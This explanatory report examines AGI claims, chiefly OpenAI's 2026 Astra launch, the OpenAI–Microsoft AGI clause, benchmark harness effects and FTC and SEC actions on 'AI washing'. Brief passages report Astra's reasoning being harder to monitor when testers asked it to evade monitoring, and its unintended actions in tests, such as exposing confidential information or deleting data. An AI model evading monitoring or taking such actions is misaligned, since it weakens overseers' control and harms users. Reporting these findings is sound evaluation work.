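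| Uses | Ban AI for detecting emotions, denying health insurance claims or replacing public school teachers | None directly | None |
| Testing and disclosure | Publish details of training data; have outsiders test systems throughout their life | Adds conditions | Companies must prove that systems work as claimed |
| Labour | Let unions bargain over AI at work | None directly | None |
| Energy and data centres | Stop or slow new sites until protections exist; cap subsidies; require new renewable power | Could limit large training runs | None |

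The competition measures match AI Now's diagnosis most closely. If Microsoft could not both own a cloud business and sell foundation models, it would have less reason to tie a developer to its own computers. Separation would also make the largest models harder to fund, because cloud companies have been among the few backers able to pay for them. Alder, the imaginary laboratory that trains ever larger models and calls them nearly AGI, could lose its main investor, but separation would not restrict what it says about its models.

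The labour proposals have the best record so far. Nurses have won two disputes that did not depend on whether AGI was near. In Los Angeles, they won a promise from University of Southern California hospitals not to replace them with AI. At Kaiser Permanente, they stopped management from introducing a system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed.

AI Now's proposal on data centres comes closest to a halt in research. Companies need data centres to train the largest models, so a long pause in construction would eventually limit training, as Sanders's draft bill to halt construction would have done. But AI Now wants to protect neighbours, water supplies and electricity customers, and its pause would end once those protections were in place. A company could then train any model it liked in a data centre that ran on new wind power.

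AI Now comes closest to restricting claims when it insists that companies prove their systems "work as claimed". This requirement would catch false statements about existing products, but it would be much harder to apply to a forecast that AGI will arrive in three years, because there is no system to test.

### Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harms

AI Now also objects that talk of AGI takes up political attention. Like Bender, the institute thinks that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, and it adds that they reduce the political debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In its reply to the editorial, *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

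*AGI Hype*, a post on an internet forum, argues that a company that cares only about profit should prefer politicians to worry about AGI rather than present systems. If AGI arrives, nobody can predict what will happen to the industry, whatever the law says. If it does not, laws aimed at present systems would limit the industry's power, while laws aimed at AGI would leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI.

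The argument depends on laws about AGI not affecting ordinary AI. But the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would affect it, because its pause would stop companies from training any model above 10²⁵ operations even if AGI never came. The post also includes the caveat that incentives cannot show what anyone intends. One commenter raised the more basic objection that if AGI is close, people should choose policies for that situation, even if the warnings also suit Altman.

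Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to groups, one of which read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

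Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

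| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

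A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the values upwards to allow for chance results. Only one of the seven changes, in the second study, goes in the direction the critics predict. It narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

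The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what happens after years of such coverage. Another limitation is that the control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests.

Survey respondents can rate their worry about both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, but a committee of lawmakers that spends its only free morning on extinction cannot also spend it on misinformation. Lawmakers also hear from lobbyists every week, and they may act on an issue because of a donor, a party leader or a rival country without having changed their minds about which risk is worse. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

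Researchers could test the charge against lawmakers by counting the hearings, bills and staff time spent on each kind of risk, and checking whether work on present harms shrinks when work on AGI grows. Individual cases give mixed evidence. Senator Schumer opened his 2023 meeting by asking experts for their p(doom), but Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, a halt to data centres and a tax on AI companies' stock within one year.

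Campaigners may do better to talk about present harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot imagine themselves in the scenarios described.

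## OpenAI's 2026 statement that the AGI era has begun

### The contract that gave AGI a price

A vague definition of AGI is a bigger problem in a contract than in a promise to investors, because it can cost one side billions of dollars. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a term in their contract for nearly seven years. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, which left AGI itself out of the deal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' later statements.

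OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" left plenty of room for interpretation. Even the threat of declaring AGI gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, its biggest backer. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the declaration too early (Fortune, 2025).

Under a 2023 agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft kept private, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "capability" to generate all the profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Deep View reports that Microsoft's share was $93 billion, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could in principle pay it in full. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars at the time, which made a declaration of AGI look far off. But "capability" is a looser standard than profits already earned, and OpenAI might have tried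 to meet it with a forecast.

This definition had little to do with intelligence. It might have included a mediocre chatbot with enough paying customers, and it would have excluded a machine that proved great theorems but gave them away.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to avoid being precise about AGI. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Wired report that people at OpenAI had argued over whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because the paper might make it harder to declare AGI. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by then, was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered abandoning the deal.

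The two companies compromised that October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. According to OpenAI (2025), once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI.

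Microsoft therefore still stood to lose from a declaration, but less than before. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which would offset part of the lost revenue. If OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft $1 billion, Microsoft's share of the money OpenAI kept would be worth about $270 million, leaving Microsoft with a net loss of roughly $730 million.

In April 2026 the companies removed the trigger. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft gained certainty about the payments but gave up its exclusive licence, and OpenAI can no longer end the payments early.

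| Agreement | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What OpenAI would gain from a declaration | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Freedom from its main partner | Commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion | The same, but much later | The same, after it could expect full repayment |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | An end to revenue payments and exclusivity | Revenue, exclusivity and research methods, but not models before 2032 |
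| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing under the contract | Nothing under the contract |

Four months later, OpenAI's president said that AGI had probably arrived. The October agreement, which was no longer in force, would have required a panel of experts to examine the claim if OpenAI had declared it formally. By then, nobody outside the company had that duty. But nobody could accuse him of claiming AGI to get out of a debt to Microsoft.

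### What Altman and Brockman said

Sam Altman had been playing down the term AGI since at least January 2025, when he called it "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He went further in a Sources podcast episode, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September 2026, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. He still thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Asked how significant a declaration would be, he said it would have no significance at all.

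The next day Altman told Axios (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". He apparently still used the term as praise, though he had stopped defending it as a category.

On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters on Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing from The New Stack, a technology site. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a few years might date AGI's creation to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI,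 he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era".

In remarks to the Washington Post, Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, then added, "I think we're there" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). NDTV quotes a similar version from The Verge: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

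Some of these remarks are very cautious, since it would be hard to prove that a feeling is unreasonable or that future historians will not pick Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era" is unqualified, and several publications used it as their headline. Calling AGI a spiritual concept is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's use of test scores to promote Astra, because no score can show that a spiritual concept has been reached.

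Greg Brockman gave a more persuasive reason for the vagueness in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said that people have their own definitions and that AGI has become "this blurry thing". This is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. They concluded that researchers should choose more specific goals, but Brockman kept using the word.

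### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI's launch page does not call Astra AGI and uses the term only in the name of ARC Prize's tests. A page that OpenAI published for business customers a week later does not use the term either, although it describes Astra as "built for all the work businesses need to get done". *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, an announcement on the company's community forum, mentions AGI once, in a sentence about ensuring that it benefits all of humanity. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI, though its president believed "we're there".

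A rule that covered only advertisements and product pages would therefore have missed Brockman's statement. OpenAI did put other large claims in writing, and some are easier to check. The launch page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and the best model for software engineering to date. The forum announcement opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". OpenAI's figures on the launch page both support and undermine such claims.

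| Claim | Figure in its favour | Figure against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most intelligent model | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, well ahead of every rival listed | 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7 |
| Best model for software engineering | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 55.8% for the nearest rival | 67.0 on a combined index of coding agents, against 68.1 for Claude Opus 5 |
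| Can do anything you can do on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% | The same 72.6%, which is well short of everything |

The broad intelligence index also gives little support to Brockman's description of Astra as a "generational leap", because Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.9. Other tests show a much bigger jump, such as AutomationBench, where Astra's score was more than twice Sol's. Whether "most intelligent" is true depends on which of these tests a reader cares about, which is a smaller version of the problem with "AGI".

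Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI thinks carefully about whether to describe AI as a person or as a tool. His interviewer found the launch post "very matter of fact" compared with competitors' announcements, with many practical uses and little grandeur. Much of the post fits that description, but it also praises Astra's "judgment", says it "excels at exercising care", and quotes a customer who compares the model to a discerning lawyer.

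### Who objected, and what they wanted

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote on social media the following Monday that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the hardware that AI companies need, so his endorsement is weak evidence for the claim.

ARC Prize was in a stronger position to judge because OpenAI relied on its test. The launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals,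 unlike most of life. ARC Prize asked nothing of OpenAI, but it promised to publish results from both of its test set-ups and label them clearly.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but a system could fail a child's task and still outperform adults at most paid work, so such a failure would count against only some definitions of AGI. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but doubted that it was irrelevant to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation above $852 billion.

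Rebecca Johnson, the governance researcher who had asked which humans AI was supposed to be smarter than, said the hype was misleading because it moved "far too quickly" from results on particular tests to claims about an era. She did not believe Astra was AGI, since nobody has a stable definition or measure of AGI. That is a good reason to reject OpenAI's confidence, but it is an equally good reason not to be confident that Astra falls short.

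López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, gave the harshest response. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, he called the talk of AGI "a major marketing strategy designed to attract venture capital". He described Astra as a machine for generating synthetic media that works only on the form of language, with no connection to meaning. He also pointed out that some of its most spectacular results needed extra tools and memory.

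His point about memory is correct, as ARC Prize's results show. His point about meaning is less useful for judging what Astra can do. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the program that wrote it understands the theorem, and a program can break into a browser without understanding it. Readers who took "synthetic media generation machine" as a guide to Astra's abilities would seriously underestimate it. López de Mántaras himself seems more worried that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI admits this, and its tests found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when testers explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

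Siegler, a technology columnist, thought OpenAI was "flippant". He argued that the company had done much to load the term "AGI" with meaning, and that announcing the AGI era alongside a product launch suggested the world would change overnight. He expected this to worsen a growing public backlash against AI.

These critics objected to the claim, and mostly wanted OpenAI to make it more carefully. None of them asked OpenAI to withdraw Astra or stop training its successor.

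### The case that Brockman was right

Someone who wants to defend Brockman can begin with mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a number with 100 digits, consecutive primes are about 230 apart on average, and near one with 1,000 digits they are about 2,300 apart. Mathematicians believe that pairs only 2 apart nevertheless go on for ever, but they have been able to prove this only for wider gaps. For more than a decade the best known result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. Astra then helped to prove that, for infinitely many *n*,

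*p*ₙ₊₁ − *p*ₙ ≤ 186

where *p*ₙ is the *n*th prime. The step from 240 to 186 is nine times the size of Stadlmann's. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years. These results meet Altman's description of a model that invents new things, and they are difficult to explain as clever copying. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI a quotation for its page that sounds much like Brockman's, "end of one era, start of another", though he was speaking of science and mathematics.

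The puzzle games are further evidence. They come without instructions, so Astra had to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, because a program might need far more trial and error to finish a game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were and how they affected each other.

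Astra is also good at practical work. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with about 75 for Sol. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking a newer version of the test. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, gave Astra every practical task they could think of and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

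Within eleven weeks of Astra's launch, three companies had almost perfect scores on the puzzle-game test that OpenAI had used to set Astra apart. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These scores more likely mean that the test can no longer distinguish between the best models than that all three companies have AGI. The test still distinguishes them from smaller models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%.

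### How much the scores depend on the set-up

The case against Brockman begins with how testers obtain such numbers. To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game and stores its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Testers can separately set the model's reasoning effort.

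| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model can therefore score from 17.5% to 99.9%. Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one gives a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The other shows what a customer who uses OpenAI's software can expect. A person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so it is reasonable to let a model do the same. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, adds that Nvidia had reported 100% on the public version of the games in August, using its own agent system. A high score may thus depend heavily on the software around the model.

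These results also offer an innocent explanation for why the score rose from 98.6% in a draft of the launch page shown to reporters to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the lower setting called "high". OpenAI says it reports the best score at any level of effort, so it seems to have found a better one before publication.

OpenAI changed other figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. OpenAI put the page up shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down, and restored it later that afternoon with different figures.

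- Astra's rate of hallucination, or making things up, fell from 4.2% to 2%, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. This briefly made Astra look nearly five times as reliable as Sol instead of about three times. OpenAI later restored the original figures.
- Claude Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83% by the next day. The launch page has since returned to 87.8%.
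- On an internal hacking test, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra look less impressive.
- Two Claude models gained between one and two points on a medical test.

OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because settings often still change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford thought the changes might be an example of "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions until the results improve. They also complained that Astra's system card, its technical safety document, does not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

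The changes went in both directions, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply inflating Astra's results. But even its final figures can mislead. Astra scored 39% on the hacking test, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote on another copy of the page that Sol's score was low because of a limit on the number of steps, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is only about three and a half times that. The two copies also give different mathematics scores for a rival model, Claude Fable 5, with 87.8% in one and 90.2% in the other.

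Astra still leads in mathematics, beating even the highest of the rival scores by seven points. The dispute matters more for anyone who hopes test scores will settle whether AGI has arrived, because the company making the claim also chooses many of the settings. Chen made the most useful request, which is that companies report what changed about the test when they revise a score. A company could comply with this modest claim restriction without slowing its research.

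### Astra and the charter's definition

The charter requires autonomy as well as better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work, and Astra comes closest to meeting the autonomy requirement. It can work through a long task in ordinary software, ask questions while it keeps working, and make sensible assumptions if nobody replies. OpenAI has trained it to wait for approval before consequential decisions, but that doesn't mean it is incapable of acting alone.

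Apart from ARC Prize's games, the tables on the launch page compare Astra with other models and not with people. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests computer tasks from many professions. People might fail some of these tasks too, so Astra's failure rates alone don't show that it is less capable than a human worker. Without a human score, the AutomationBench result supports neither Brockman nor his critics, because Astra would be ahead of experienced staff if they scored 35% but far behind them if they scored 90%.

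The phrase "most economically valuable work" is a still greater obstacle. Much paid work is physical, including nursing, building, cooking and driving, and nothing in the launch material shows Astra doing any of it. The charter does not exclude physical work, although Fortune, describing the definition in 2025, limited it to "cognitive tasks". Even for office jobs, tests tend to cover tasks with a clear result, such as a finished spreadsheet, and leave out much of the working week, such as calming an angry client or noticing that a manager has asked for the wrong thing.

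The published evidence therefore does not show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, at least if we count only work on a computer, but the burden of proof is on the person making the claim. Brockman's claim is better supported under OpenAI's looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", because a model that improves on decades of number theory is smarter than nearly everyone at something important. But that definition is so loose that customers and investors learn very little from knowing that a system meets it.

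The answer depends on how AGI is defined. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Astra can keep notes across long coding sessions and search its earlier work. Brockman considers it a detail whether memories are stored in such notes or in the model itself, as long as the system learns and adapts. Someone who wants an AI colleague that gets better at its job every month may disagree, because a person who has to look everything up in a diary has not learned it in the usual sense.

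The charge that "Welcome to the AGI era" overclaims is therefore reasonable but limited. Brockman claimed more than the evidence supports under OpenAI's official definition of AGI. But he acknowledged that the term was fuzzy and that the opinion was his own, and the abilities behind his claim are real. The forum's promise that Astra can do anything you can do on a computer is a clearer case of overclaiming, because OpenAI's own test of computer use contradicts it.

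### Whether such language makes people trust AI too much

López de Mántaras also argued that programs like Astra imitate human language so well that people attribute to them a thinking mind and intentions they don't have. Gebru and colleagues had raised a similar worry about the language of the pause letter. If they are right, Brockman's statement would harm users as well as investors.

López de Mántaras cites no experiment, but researchers could test the idea as Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about extinction. They could, for example, show 2,000 people the same ten chatbot answers, two of them wrong, and tell half the people that the answers came from "an AGI" and the other half that they came from "a language model". They could then count how many wrong answers each group accepted. They would also have to count the correct answers each group rejected, because trusting a reliable system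 more is not a mistake.

The human-like style of the answers would need a separate test. Researchers could give half of each group answers written in a warm first-person style and the other half the same facts in a plain list. If only the style affected people's trust, getting companies to stop talking about AGI would not protect anyone. If the AGI label also affected trust, critics would have a strong argument for restricting its use in advertising.

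The risk is greater with a system that acts than with one that only answers questions. OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In its internal test of computer use, which covers outcomes such as exposing confidential information and deleting data, Astra produced unintended outcomes 2.4% of the time, or 1.8% with an automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI chose the test tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rate in an ordinary office should be lower. But an office that stopped checking Astra's work because it believed Astra was an AGI would be less likely to notice the mistakes it did make.

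## How consumer and securities regulators treat exaggerated AI claims

When OpenAI launched Astra, it promised that the model could do anything a customer can do on a computer, and its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Under US law, the promise is riskier because a regulator can test it, while the president's remark is probably safe even though it sounds grander.

Two federal agencies handle most exaggerated AI claims: the FTC, which protects consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. Both have relied on old rules against deception rather than an AI-specific law. SEC officials call the problem "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated statements about a firm's use of AI or what its AI can do. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) explains that the term comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental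 claims.

### How the law tests a claim

A regulator first asks whether customers would take the statement as a checkable fact. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, while "twice the caffeine of our rivals" is an objective claim. Context can change the answer. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough.

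The statement must also matter to the person who hears it. Pizza Hut lost its case because it had not shown that the slogan affected what anyone bought. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim about a product matters to buyers. In securities law, a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

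A company can't easily dismiss its talk of AGI as trivial. If an investor expects AGI to make the company worth $10 trillion, a statement that raises the apparent chance of AGI by one percentage point adds $100 billion to its apparent value.

The last step is substantiation, which means the FTC expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim made without one can be unlawful even if it later turns out to be true. If an ad says that tests prove a claim, the advertiser must have those tests. The amount of evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect.

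Securities law has no exact equivalent of this last step. The SEC must show that a statement was false or misleading and, for the most serious fraud charges, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it. Carelessness is enough for some lesser charges. Unlike the SEC, shareholders who sue for fraud must also prove that the false statement caused them a loss.

### Three sentences about the same model

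Suppose a company makes each of these statements about a chatbot it sells.

| Statement | Is it a factual claim? | Would it matter? | Evidence the company would need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably not | Perhaps to investors | Probably none |
| "Our model is AGI" | Arguable | Very likely | Proof that the model is what buyers understand by AGI |
| "Our model outperforms professionals on 80% of tasks" | Yes | Yes | A fair comparison with professionals on representative tasks |

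The slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" does not mention a product or make a measurable claim. It would be harder to defend if the company printed it above a price and a chart of the model outperforming office workers. Buyers might then reasonably think the product was AGI, much as the pizza slogan took on a different meaning when it appeared beside the sauce comparisons.

A company that advertises "Our model is AGI" is making what looks like a factual claim, but it could argue that a term with no agreed definition is too vague to be false. The FTC could respond with evidence of what customers think the term means. If it surveyed 1,000 customers and 600 thought AGI meant software that does any office job as well as a trained employee, the company would need evidence that its model can do that. The company's defence would be much stronger if the customers gave hundreds of different answers.

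A company that has published its own definition of AGI faces more legal risk if it calls a model AGI. If OpenAI did so, a regulator could reasonably hold it to the definition in its charter. The test scores OpenAI published for Astra would not be enough to show that the model met that definition.

How much a declaration of AGI matters can depend on the company's contracts. While OpenAI's deal with Microsoft still had its AGI clause, Microsoft's shareholders would have wanted to know whether such a declaration was true. A declaration today might move share prices but would not affect the deal.

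"Our model outperforms professionals on 80% of tasks" is the easiest of the three to prosecute. Suppose the company tested 100 tasks, chosen at random, and the model won 80. The usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.08

The true figure is therefore probably between 72% and 88%, which is close enough for most purposes. The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. If all 100 were short writing exercises, the result would be weak evidence of how well the model could do a lawyer's or an accountant's whole job, and an advertisement that said only "tasks" would mislead. The company would also have to show that it had compared the model with competent professionals who had reasonable time and their normal tools.

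The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to remove percentages from its marketing and keep the slogans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to make specific claims that others can test. Courts tolerate puffery because they assume that reasonable people do not rely on it. This assumption is fair for coffee advertising but doubtful for AGI, since Microsoft backed OpenAI before OpenAI had a product.

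### The FTC: a robot lawyer and a faulty detector

FTC staff published a warning about AI claims on 27 February 2023, less than a month before the pause letter. Michael Atleson, an attorney in the agency's advertising division, wrote it, according to Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*. He thought years of science fiction had primed Americans to believe marketers' pitches about AI.

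Atleson accepted that "artificial intelligence" has many possible definitions, but wrote that "one thing is for sure: it's a marketing term", in a passage quoted in Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check*. Sam Altman later dismissed AGI in similar words, but a term's use in marketing gives an advertising regulator a reason to pay attention to it.

The FTC staff post gave advertisers four questions to ask themselves. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check*, these included whether they were exaggerating what their product could do and whether they were promising that it did something better than a product without AI. The post was advice and carried no penalty of its own.

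The FTC turned to penalties in September 2024, when it announced five cases called Operation AI Comply. The best known was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company said customers could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time" and that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained any lawyers.

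DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also agreed not to claim, without evidence, that it could substitute for any professional service. A company that says its model outperforms professionals is making a similar claim. The lack of testing was enough for the case, so no one had to decide whether DoNotPay's boldest claim, its prediction about the legal industry, would come true.

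Three of the other cases involved people who sold online shops with promises of easy money. Ascend Ecom said its "cutting edge" AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month, and the FTC alleged that it had defrauded them of at least $25 million. FBA Machine cost its customers more than $15.9 million. The main lies in these cases were about income. Mentioning AI made them more believable, but the schemes would have been fraudulent without it.

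The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews. The FTC objected that the reviews contained invented details, so its complaint was about what people could do with the product rather than how Rytr described it. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case, whereas all five had supported the DoNotPay complaint. This suggests that action against false claims has wider political support than action against AI tools themselves. The agency has since reversed its decision on Rytr, partly to fit the current administration's AI policy, according to BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*, but deceptive reviews remain illegal.

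The FTC continued to act against false AI claims after the change of administration. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a program that detects AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The agency's consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

Workado had advertised the figure as applying to all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The case is a good precedent for benchmark claims, because a company makes the same mistake when it quotes a score from one kind of task and sells the product for another.

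The FTC later made the order final by a vote of 3–0. When Workado makes a claim about how well its detector works, it must have competent and reliable evidence for the claim and must keep that evidence. The order lists no payment. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. A company that exaggerates once may therefore have to do little more than withdraw the advertisement.

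### The SEC: secret workers and missing technology

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia, of Toronto, had said for years that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big", but it did not have the AI it described. Global Predictions, of San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". SEC (2024) reported that both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

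Later cases concern companies that raised money from investors by describing their own products.

| Company | What it told people | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI learned from clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It offered "expert AI-driven forecasts" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
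| Presto | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People intervened in the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | Contract workers entered many orders by hand | Founder awaiting trial |
| GenesisAI | Its revenue would reach up to $250 million by 2024 | The projections had no reasonable basis | $50,000 penalty for the founder, plus repayment |

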